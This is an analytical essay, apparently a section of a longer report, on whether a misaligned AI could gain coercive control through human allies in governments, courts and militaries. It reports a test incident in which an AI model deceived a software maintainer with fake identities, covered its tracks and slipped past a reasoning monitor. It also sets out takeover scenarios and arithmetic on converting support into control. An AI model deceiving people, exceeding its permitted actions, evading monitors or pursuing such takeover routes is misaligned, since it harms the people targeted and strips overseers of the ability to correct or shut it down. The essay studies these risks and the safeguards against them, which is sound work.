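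The main obstacle to using these experiments to predict conversion is that none of them asked anyone to give or obey an unlawful order. Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address. When Colonel Cho Sung-hyun stopped reinforcements from reaching South Korea's National Assembly, he risked punishment if Yoon won. Dragging the lawmakers out instead would have put him at risk of prison if Yoon lost. An average effect on survey participants is weak evidence of what people do when either choice could ruin them.

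The experiments may also measure the wrong belief. If Singh is right that officers back the side they expect to win, an AI could affect a coup without changing anyone's politics, by convincing officers that their colleagues had already picked a side, as Yeltsin's supporters did in 1991. A useful experiment would give serving officers a realistic order and vary whether it is lawful, who gives it and what the officers believe others will do.

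Someone planning a takeover would also care more about finding the few willing officers than about the average officer. Suppose one officer in fifty could be persuaded to join. An AI that sounded out 500 of them would find ten, which might be enough to command the units around a parliament. But any of the other 490 could report the approach, unless the AI could learn whether they were willing without revealing the plan.

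## What deployed AI systems and their users have shown so far

In July 2026 an AI model tried to pressure a stranger into approving malicious code, although nobody had asked it to persuade anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given a hacking exercise on a simulated network to Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Mythos 5 could also reach the real internet, where it looked for another way to solve the exercise. It chose its own audience and message, whereas researchers chose both in the laboratory experiments on persuasion.

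### The maintainer who refused

Open-source software projects let anyone propose a change, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected the change.

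A maintainer holds a small office, because the project's rules let that person approve code that other people's computers then run. Mythos 5 therefore needed to win over only one person. It presumably invented the supporters to make the maintainer think that others already agreed. Yeltsin's side used the same trick during the Soviet coup of 1991.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One agent also gained helpers that week, though they were other AI agents. It left public messages offering to work with agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

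The test conditions made this behavior more likely. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, though it misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. As far as AISI could tell, everything Mythos 5 did was meant to solve the exercise. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The July incident is good evidence that a model will deceive people as a means to an end, but very weak evidence that any model has power as a goal.

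AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four pieces, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

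So asking an AI about its intentions is a poor way to predict what it will do, much as a survey is for a colonel. The simulations are also imperfect, because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in separate simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did, sometimes using fake identities.

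In another of the incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have caught this. The monitor would have missed the upload, because the reasoning persuaded it, seemingly unintentionally, that the environment was simulated and that nobody would get hurt.

AISI stopped the July runs within about an hour of noticing unusual data leaving one of its systems, but the behavior had begun three days earlier. AISI reasonably judged that in several cases the behavior came close to succeeding, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. One careful maintainer can stop one attempt, but a more capable model could approach many maintainers.

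### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was warm and flattering, and protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o. In response, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to a new model.

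Attachment was only part of the #Keep4o protest. *AI model shutdowns prompt emotional responses and user protests* summarizes a study of 1,482 posts, in which about 27 percent showed an emotional bond with the model and about 13 percent mentioned depending on it for work, so at least 60 percent showed neither. Some people may simply have resented the company for changing a product they paid for.

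On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and promised organized resistance, but this time the protest failed and OpenAI retired the model on schedule. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's count, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's following, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users was 2 percent of those who could choose it. ChatGPT has so many users that even 0.1 percent was probably several hundred thousand people.

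Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface even after its retirement from ChatGPT, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people making their own substitutes before the deadline.

None of this is evidence that GPT-4o had a plan, because training a model partly on users' approval can make people love it even if the model has no aim of being loved. The protesters were defending something they wanted for themselves, so most of them were not persuaded allies in the full sense. But the case shows that people will organize to stop a company from switching off an AI, and that they can win in a day if enough of them are paying customers. They had no other way to make OpenAI keep the model. None of them could forbid its retirement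 by law or send police to prevent it, and once their numbers fell, OpenAI could ignore them.

### A cabinet secretary's letter

The US government has shown that it has much more power to withdraw an AI than a company's customers have to defend one. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Anthropic disabled them that day, although it disagreed with the order and described the withdrawal as the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

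The government was worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government imposed an export license requirement on the company by letter, without needing approval from a court or legislature. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this use of export controls unprecedented.

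In a second letter, the Commerce Department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. The department noted in the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the policy as volatile.

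For now, people can withdraw a leading AI within hours, at least when one company runs it on computers it controls and obeys the law. The order would have done little against a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) people had already downloaded. It also restricted access to Anthropic's models without requiring the company to delete them. Nobody has reported either model resisting, so the order did not test how a model behaves when it is trying to stay in use.

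The secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed both the order and the letter that relaxed it. There is no sign that an AI influenced him, but the episode shows how few people decide such matters. An AI that wanted an order like this lifted would have to persuade only the secretary or the president, not Congress or the voters.

### AI in armies, police forces and ministries

An AI system is harder to withdraw once institutions depend on it. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence and find targets. US commanders use Maven, software from Palantir that combines satellite images with other data and suggests targets. NATO bought a version in 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon began offering commercial chatbots to its roughly three million personnel. Some Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target an operator has chosen, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio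 link.

In each of these cases a person can overrule the software, at least formally. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not human approval of every shot. The power to overrule software is also of little use without enough time to check its output. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* reported that Israeli officers had often spent about 20 seconds checking each man a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts.

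Police officers use facial recognition to find suspects and language models to draft reports, but they still make the arrests and sign the reports. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driver's license photo to a blurry video. Under the 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone because of a match alone.

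Civil administrations have sometimes removed the human check altogether. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful method to calculate welfare debts automatically, and the government pursued more than 400,000 people for payment. Robodebt was simple arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense, but clerks handling the files one by one might have noticed that the debts made no sense, or refused to send the letters. A government that automates such work loses some of the people who could say no, whether the orders come from an elected minister, a would-be dictator or an AI.

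Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a government post, though only in name. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would rid tenders of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, rather than appointing the software itself, so he can change Diella or switch it off. The state information agency built Diella, and in December 2025 prosecutors had the agency's director put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

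Diella's title therefore gives it no power over the people who control it. The title may still weaken accountability. Members of parliament can question a human minister about a suspicious contract and threaten that minister's career, but they would learn little from questioning Diella, and Rama could blame the software for a decision he had wanted.

### Who sets the limits on military use

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that this led to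 a ban on government use of Anthropic's technology.

Courts have split over the two separate legal designations that Hegseth's department relied on. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which had agreed to put its models on classified networks at the end of February, just as the talks with Anthropic were collapsing.

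A company that refuses certain uses of its AI can be a check on a government, somewhat like an officer who refuses an order, but the check seems weak when a competitor will take the contract. Limiting use to "all lawful purposes" also protects people only as long as someone other than the ruler decides what is lawful. Hitler's cabinet, for example, declared the killings of June and July 1934 lawful the day after they ended.

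There is also a case for the Pentagon's position. If a company could decide which orders its software carries out, whoever won over the company's managers would have some control over the army, and that could be the company's own AI. The dispute is between two groups of people over who commands the software. Claude took no part in it, so the dispute is not evidence about whether an AI would resist its commanders.

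President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

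"Involved" could describe a general who plans a strike or a lieutenant who has 20 seconds to object to one. Even a strict requirement for human involvement would only stop machines from acting alone, so an officer whom an AI had persuaded would still satisfy it.

### The steps of a conversion observed so far

| Step | Closest observation | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tries, unprompted, to win over someone with authority | Mythos 5 and the software maintainer | It failed, and its aim was to solve an exercise |
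| People act to keep an AI running | The GPT-4o protests | They acted for their own reasons and had no coercive power |
| Coercive institutions come to rely on AI | Targeting software, facial recognition, military chatbots | People chose these systems for their own purposes and can replace them |
| An AI receives formal office | Diella in Albania | The prime minister controls it |
| Officials use their posts to protect an AI from withdrawal | None known | The June 2026 order went the other way |
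| An AI's allies capture courts, police or armed forces for it | None known | Everything |

The first four rows involve different systems in different countries, and no observed step led to the next. Mythos 5 had no devoted public, and GPT-4o's admirers held no important offices. Diella has the title of minister, but there is no sign that it has goals. To turn influence into control, one system, or several working together, would need to combine all of these elements. The steps in the last two rows are also the ones that would let an AI keep its position after people had changed their minds about it.

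The absence of known cases there is only moderately reassuring, because investigators mostly find clumsy attempts. AISI noticed Mythos 5 because of an unusual data transfer. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as its first four, but it was looking for tests in which a model had reached the internet. Neither method would reveal a chatbot that had slowly gained a minister's trust by giving mostly good advice. The evidence would be in private conversations, and the minister might see nothing in them to report.

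## Scenarios in which an AI gains coercive control through human allies

Nobody has yet seen an AI's allies capture a court or a police force for it, so the detailed accounts of how that could happen are all scenarios, stories about the future that are meant to be realistic. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. It is meant to predict accurately, though it depicts only one of many possible futures.

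Writing a scenario exposes gaps in an argument because the writer has to decide who gives each order and why nobody stops it. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, people learn that an AI is misaligned and shut it down, and it does not resist. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, later admitted that this was a flaw. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if the AI fought back.

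A scenario cannot show how likely its events are. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a one in nine chance of coming true. Other stories may lead to the same result, so the total risk could be much higher. Writers also choose some events for convenience. The 2026 scenario ends with a treaty that holds, which its main writer, Steven Veld, chose largely because it was easier to model than a world war. He was surprised that his ending so closely resembled one in *AI 2027*, and wondered whether he had lacked imagination. The same group produced both stories, so their agreement is weak evidence.

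Some scenarios leave no room for an AI takeover. In one from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, AI hits technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent. Its models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026, and that part has already proved wrong. But if progress did stop soon, a misaligned AI would have to rely on human soldiers indefinitely.

### Allies in office command existing police and soldiers

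Holden Karnofsky described an early version of this route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He asked whether AI systems could overpower people, not whether they would want to. He estimated that even if each system were only as capable as a skilled person, the developer of the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. But people could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need a place where they were safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky called a headquarters.

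Human allies could provide AI systems with a headquarters. The AIs might recruit them through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs were in charge, and the allies could then rent servers and buy property in their own names. The AIs might also make a deal with a government to protect their territory. Once the AIs had enough weapons and allies, other countries would hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

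*AI 2027* describes how an AI could win over officials in the country that built it. In its "race" ending, a committee of company managers and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that some researchers suspect is misaligned. The AI's successor, Agent-5, advises cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress, most of whom talk with it for hours every day. It gives excellent advice and arranges trades between them, for example by mentioning what a certain senator wants and might offer in return. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at this point, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works "within the existing political establishment". A shorter version of *AI 2027* describes the US government as "sufficiently captured" to make a shutdown very unlikely, even before the AI has an army of robots.

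The story has little to say about courts and police. The missing steps might look like this.

1. A minister asks the AI for advice on appointments and legal disputes, and the advice is usually good.
2. On its advice, the minister declares the AI's data centers essential to national security and posts police outside them.
3. Evidence of misalignment comes out, and a court orders the government to switch the AI off.
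4. The minister appeals and tells the police to keep everyone out, and the president dismisses officials who want to obey the court.
5. Crowds gather at the data centers, and the police arrest their leaders.

The first orders require little of the police. Guarding a building is ordinary work, and the officers would think they were obeying a minister, not an AI. The last two steps require the same obedience as a self-coup, and President Yoon's officers in South Korea would not obey him when he attempted one.

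The AI could make that obedience more likely. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, includes a short story in which most military personnel take advice from the same AI system. A few officers gain control of it and have it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and hardly anyone resists. Singh found that rebels seize broadcasting stations to create the same impression, but a broadcaster can't answer each listener's doubts as an AI could. A misaligned AI that advised most of the military could say the same thing to help its own allies.

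### Officials approve automated forces that obey the AI

In *AI 2027*, commanders willingly give AI control of military force. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using its own AI to build terrifying new weapons, and promises to design better ones. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments waive regulations in special economic zones, where the AI plans the factories and human workers follow its instructions. Soon the robots are building more robots.

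The two countries then agree to stop the arms race. Their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a single new AI designed to serve both nations. The governments accept it as a guarantee of peace, but it serves a bargain between the two misaligned systems. People keep their jobs as leaders and managers, although they could no longer win a fight against the machines. The new AI waits a long time before it betrays them.

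The officials in this scenario don't have to want an AI to rule. They approve weapons for use against a foreign rival, which is a normal part of their work. A general who would never order a machine to fire on parliament might still approve the machine, and if it turns out to obey the AI, it will be too late to withdraw that approval. The AI also doesn't need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

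The 2026 scenario shows how this route might stop halfway. After the United States orders the shutdown of an AI called Agent-4, the AI offers its services to dozens of other governments. It tells them that Washington turned against it because it would not be a tool of American dominance, and that they can shut it down whenever they like. To leaders who might be tempted, it mentions that its abilities are also useful for personal and political gain. More than a dozen countries accept, at first only for low-stakes tasks. As war seems to approach, many of them put it in charge of aiming drone swarms and cruise missiles.

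The American government threatens these countries with sanctions and offers 15 percent of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections. It also has a trustworthy AI that will soon overtake Agent-4. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner see only a 10 percent chance that a takeover would succeed, so they bargain for a share of outer space instead. A reader commented that the story assumes too much competence, since polls suggest that most voters care little about AI. If the reader is right, the government might not have reacted in time.

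A scenario with a robot army has to explain who repairs and supplies the robots. *AI 2027* addresses this with factories that can eventually run without people. If an AI had combat robots but still needed human technicians and dock workers, those workers could stop its army by going on strike.

### The AI persuades the few people who command automated forces

Automated forces might instead obey people, as their designers intended, but the AI could win those people over. It would not need many of them, Forethought explains, because loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers, civil servants and workers whose refusal to cooperate can stop even a dictator today. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is already true of some oil-rich governments.

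Forethought argues that military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A president who commands robots faces neither obstacle. In one of Forethought's examples, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival power seems threatening. The president insists that they obey the commander in chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out illegal orders. In another example, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI systems. Officials resign in protest and journalists object, but the courts allow it.

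A misaligned AI advising such a president would need to persuade only one person. It could recommend closing the parliament as a way for the president to keep power, and the president might need little convincing. Forethought expects that such a coup could succeed for a while, until the misaligned systems took power from the person who had used them.

Until then, the AI's position is quite weak, because it depends on the trust of one person, the president, who commands an army. To keep its position after losing that trust, the AI would itself have to gain control of the machines, which is the previous route.

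### Armed allies may turn on the AI

As long as the police and soldiers are human, an AI's allies control all the force. Machiavelli warned princes about relying on armed helpers, and an AI without weapons would be in a weaker position than those princes. Its allies could use its advice to win and then switch it off. An ally might do this after discovering a deception, because a rival offered a pardon in exchange, or because the ally no longer needed the AI.

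The AI might be safe from shutdown if its allies could not manage without it. In the 2026 scenario, any government that switches off Agent-4 risks falling behind neighbors that keep it. But a government with a good substitute can drop an AI it distrusts. In the same scenario, the United States shuts Agent-4 down and China freezes it, because both have other powerful models.

The allies may also be afraid of each other. Five ministers may each privately suspect the AI, but the first to propose switching it off may lose office if the other four disagree, and the AI talks to all of them. Svolik described the same problem in a dictator's inner circle. This fear does not protect the AI from someone who can act alone, such as an engineer with access to the power supply.

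Armed allies do not always turn on a weak partner. In *AI 2027*, defense officials worry less about a rogue AI acting alone than about one working with a foreign adversary. A note to the story compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and later destroyed it with an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. When he reached Tlaxcala in 1520, his surviving men were exhausted, and the Tlaxcalans could have killed them. They helped him instead because they wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and they ended up as subjects of the Spanish crown. This is only one case, and people remember it because Cortés won, but it shows how a hated enemy can keep an alliance together until the weaker partner has become the stronger one.

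An AI with automated forces could also replace its allies. Forethought warns that after a coup, a human leader could replace even close supporters with loyal machines, and an AI could do the same to the leader. Armed allies are therefore a serious danger to the AI while soldiers are human, but less of one as machines take over their work.

Allies might refuse to help an AI if they expect it to turn on them later. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a company head whose AI systems secretly serve him, and notes that from the outside this scenario would look the same as one in which the AI was exploiting him and planned to turn on him. He would have to be "unreasonably confident" in systems whose goals he cannot inspect. That could deter a careful person, though probably not someone who already feared losing everything.

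### An AI that stays persuasive may not need force

The company head in this story gains control of the government without openly seizing power. His AI writes his speeches, improves his image and gives his rivals slightly worse advice. An old ally of his wins the presidency and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the president's other advisers with his own people. Foreign diplomats start negotiating with him first. Congress and the president keep their titles and ceremonies but make no real decisions. He could probably use the military's autonomous weapons to stage a coup, or use his influence over public opinion to take office by political means, but he has little reason to do either.

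An AI that can keep everyone who matters persuaded has no reason to capture courts or police as a safeguard against losing support. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 makes a similar choice to rely on persuasion. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would have to use violence, but a less convincing argument that it could do without control of institutions.

The company head converts his support into control without a coup. His AI decides which stories about him spread on most social media, and the weapons would obey it if he needed them. Early on, he also uses the law against his competitors. His AI helps persuade the government to put all of the country's AI computing power into one project, which the president does using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interests of national defense. Other companies can then no longer offer the public a rival AI that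 might expose his.

Relying on persuasion alone would also be risky over a long period. Suppose any one of 50 people could have an AI switched off, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of deciding to. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does in ten years is under 1 percent. The AI could improve its odds by watching for doubts and answering them, but the experiments that tested single conversations do not show how well that would work. A more reliable solution is to reduce the number of people who can switch it off, which means changing who controls the building, the law or the guards.

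A patient AI could therefore go for years without any visible use of force. Observers would do better to watch who could still order a shutdown and have people carry it out, because they would miss the transfer of power if they waited to see military force.

### Safeguards and the steps they block

Forethought pairs most of its proposed rules with a particular path to a coup. Several of these rules would also obstruct a misaligned AI with human allies.

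| Safeguard | Step it blocks | How a leader could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent suppliers of military AI | One AI gains control of most automated forces | End the contracts of all but one |
| AI systems that must follow the law | An ally orders machines to close a parliament | Have a friendly court declare the order lawful |
| No single person commands enough force for a coup | The AI wins over one commander | Give loyalists every post that has to approve an order |
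| People stay in key posts | Machines replace everyone who might refuse | Automate the posts during an emergency |
| Remote off switches that people control | The AI keeps its forces after people change their minds | Take charge of the switches |

**Using several suppliers** helps only if they are independent. Three factories that design their weapons with the same AI still leave the army dependent on one system. Forethought therefore also wants the suppliers to use AI from different developers. This protects well against a single developer who builds in a hidden loyalty, but less well against AI systems that cooperate with each other. Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if their AIs coordinated against people. The American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* coordinate in this way. In the 2026 scenario, the United States avoids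 the worst outcome because one supplier's AI is trustworthy and has more computing power than the others.

A rule that AI systems must follow the law would stop a leader like Yoon more easily than one like Orbán. Law-abiding systems would have refused to drag lawmakers out during a vote, but they would have enforced the changes that Fidesz passed in parliament. Forethought also asks what AI systems should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about the law. It could be dangerous if they always deferred to the courts. If a supreme court baselessly claimed all the powers of government today, the army would probably ignore it, but AI systems that always deferred to courts would enforce the claim. Forethought recommends testing systems on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them. A misaligned AI may also not have learned to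 follow the rule at all.

Dividing command among several people could make persuasion much harder. Forethought suggests sending orders through several officers, or requiring several senior officials to approve them, possibly with a court able to veto. If an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one commander, it has less than a 3 percent chance of persuading three who decide separately. The advantage mostly disappears if all three ask the same AI for advice.

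Keeping people in key posts preserves their ability to refuse orders, and such refusals helped to defeat Yoon. One of Forethought's more speculative ideas is that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising at home. Forethought also considers it especially worrying if a leader's loyal machines were to replace the employees of election commissions. But a military that keeps people in the loop is slower and may lose to one that does not. Fear of such a loss changes the generals' minds in *AI 2027*.

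### How a leader could remove them

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks some would be difficult for a leader to remove alone. For example, it says a government cannot rewrite the terms on which a company sells it AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested this. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Hegseth could not change the company's terms, so in March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

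When a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September, its majority raised a serious concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining important military operations, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. An AI that can refuse a would-be dictator can also refuse a legitimate commander during a critical operation, so any government that wants this safeguard has to accept some of that risk.

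Independent judges still limited what Hegseth could do. The San Francisco judge who struck down his other designation also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that its decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

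A leader who had captured the courts would not face these obstacles. He could declare an emergency, cancel the contracts of suppliers that insisted on limits, and have his judges rule that the robots must obey the commander in chief. He could then appoint friends to every post that had to approve an order. The remaining judges would call each step lawful, so AI systems trained to follow the law might help him take it. He could even claim to be preventing an AI-enabled coup. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum page for the report *AI-enabled coups* suggests that cynical leaders might "mitigate" the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies.

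Forethought replies that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but would not spend years dismantling safeguards to create one. This fits the evidence that most elected leaders never try to capture the institutions that could remove them. The argument is less reassuring when the leader has a misaligned AI adviser, which could point out a chance the leader had missed and draw up a plan to take it.

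Since leaders tend to capture legislatures and courts early, safeguards that only a country's own courts can enforce may not last long. Forethought therefore wants more people, including legislators from all major parties, outside auditors and allied governments, to have information about powerful AI systems and a say in their use. It also suggests spreading AI development and the supply of computing hardware across several countries. A president who had packed the supreme court would then still have to bargain with a foreign government that controlled some of the chips.

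## Estimates of how fast an AI's allies could make its position hold by force

An AI that relies on popular human allies has only until they lose their popularity to gain control of police, soldiers or machines that could protect it afterwards. Nobody has measured how long that would take. Simple arithmetic, using assumed rather than measured numbers, can still show which facts matter most.

### Fading support against conversion time

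Suppose the share of people who support the AI's allies starts at *S* and halves every *H* months. If the allies need at least *M* to be safe from removal, they stay safe for *H* × log₂(*S*/*M*) months. The logarithm is the number of halvings it takes for support to fall from *S* to *M*. If *S* is 55 percent, *M* is 40 percent and *H* is 24 months, support reaches *M* after 0.46 of a halving, or about 11 months.

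The table also assumes a 5 percent chance each month that someone exposes the attempt and stops it. It applies both assumptions to three conversion times: the 53 days Hitler needed to free himself from parliament, the 18 months he needed to win over the army, and the five-year cutoff between fast and slow declines of democracy in Walz's data.

| Conversion time | Support left at the end | Chance of escaping exposure | Half-life needed for support to last |
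|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (about 53 days) | 52% | 0.90 | 4 months |
| 18 months | 33% | 0.40 | 39 months |
| 60 months | 10% | 0.05 | 131 months |

Only the two-month conversion finishes before support runs out. The 18-month one is seven months too late.

But 24 months is a short half-life for an ordinary leader's support. Gallup's *Approval Typically Falls 5 Points in a President's Second Year* covers eight elected American presidents, starting with Eisenhower. A fall of that size, from 55 to 50 percent in a year, implies a half-life of about seven years, and support would then last 40 months. Harry Truman's approval fell much faster, from 79 percent in his first year to 42 percent in his second, a half-life of 13 months. Public Seminar (2025) summarizes a study of 16 countries in which average approval of the government fell from about 50 percent in 2020–21 to about 35 percent in 2022–23.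 That implies a half-life of nearly four years, which would give the allies 21 months. This figure is rough because the pandemic had inflated the earlier ratings and some of the governments changed in between.

Support doesn't halve at a constant rate either. Using more than 25,000 polls from 22 countries, Müller and Louwerse (2018) found in *The electoral cycle effect in parliamentary democracies* that governing parties, on average, lost support during the first half of a term and then recovered only slightly. The model is therefore more believable for the first year or two than for the fifth, when it leaves the allies with an implausible 10 percent. In a study of 271 leaders, *Executive Approval Dynamics in Presidential and Parliamentary Democratic Regimes*, Martínez-Gallardo, Love and colleagues (2025) found that presidents start with a larger boost than prime ministers and lose support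 faster. An AI that had won over a new president would therefore have more support to convert and more reason to convert it quickly.

The minimum *M* is just as uncertain. If the allies need only 30 percent support, they keep enough for 21 months, but if they need 50 percent, they keep enough for only three. Allies who fall below the minimum also don't automatically lose office. President Yoon still held office with approval around 20 percent because the next election was more than two years away.

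### Which assumption matters most

Conversion time matters most. A two-month conversion finishes in time under every half-life and minimum mentioned so far, and it still has an 81 percent chance of escaping exposure if the monthly risk is 10 percent instead of 5. For a five-year conversion, that chance falls from 55 percent at a monthly risk of 1 percent to almost zero at 10 percent. The 5 percent figure is a guess, since there are no known attempts from which to calculate it.

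The model probably makes fast conversions look too safe, because some of the risk of exposure comes with each step rather than each month. If a conversion takes ten steps, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving the plan away, the plan has a 60 percent chance of staying secret whether the conversion lasts two months or five years. Fast conversions may also follow a long period of hidden preparation. Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in one night, but his intelligence chief had spent more than a year placing friendly officers. The calculation should include that time if someone could have exposed the plan during it.

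### How control of the media changes the half-life

Suppose the allies gain control of the main media in month six, and this doubles the half-life of their support from 24 months to 48. The five months they had left become ten, so their support lasts 16 months instead of 11. If they wait until month ten, they gain only one month. An 18-month conversion would finish in time only if they controlled the media by about month four.

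Guriev and Treisman's *The Popularity of Authoritarian Leaders* (2020) gives some reason to expect such an effect. In surveys from more than 140 countries, hidden censorship was associated with higher approval of autocrats, but approval fell when citizens noticed the censorship. In the example, if people noticed the takeover in month six and approval immediately dropped five points, support would run out in month eight, three months sooner than if the allies had left the media alone.

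Rulers also gain from controlling how popular they seem. In an experiment that Good Authority describes, Russians who learned that Putin's approval had been declining became less likely to support him, and the researchers concluded that the change was sincere. An AI's allies might therefore want to control opinion polls as well as newspapers.

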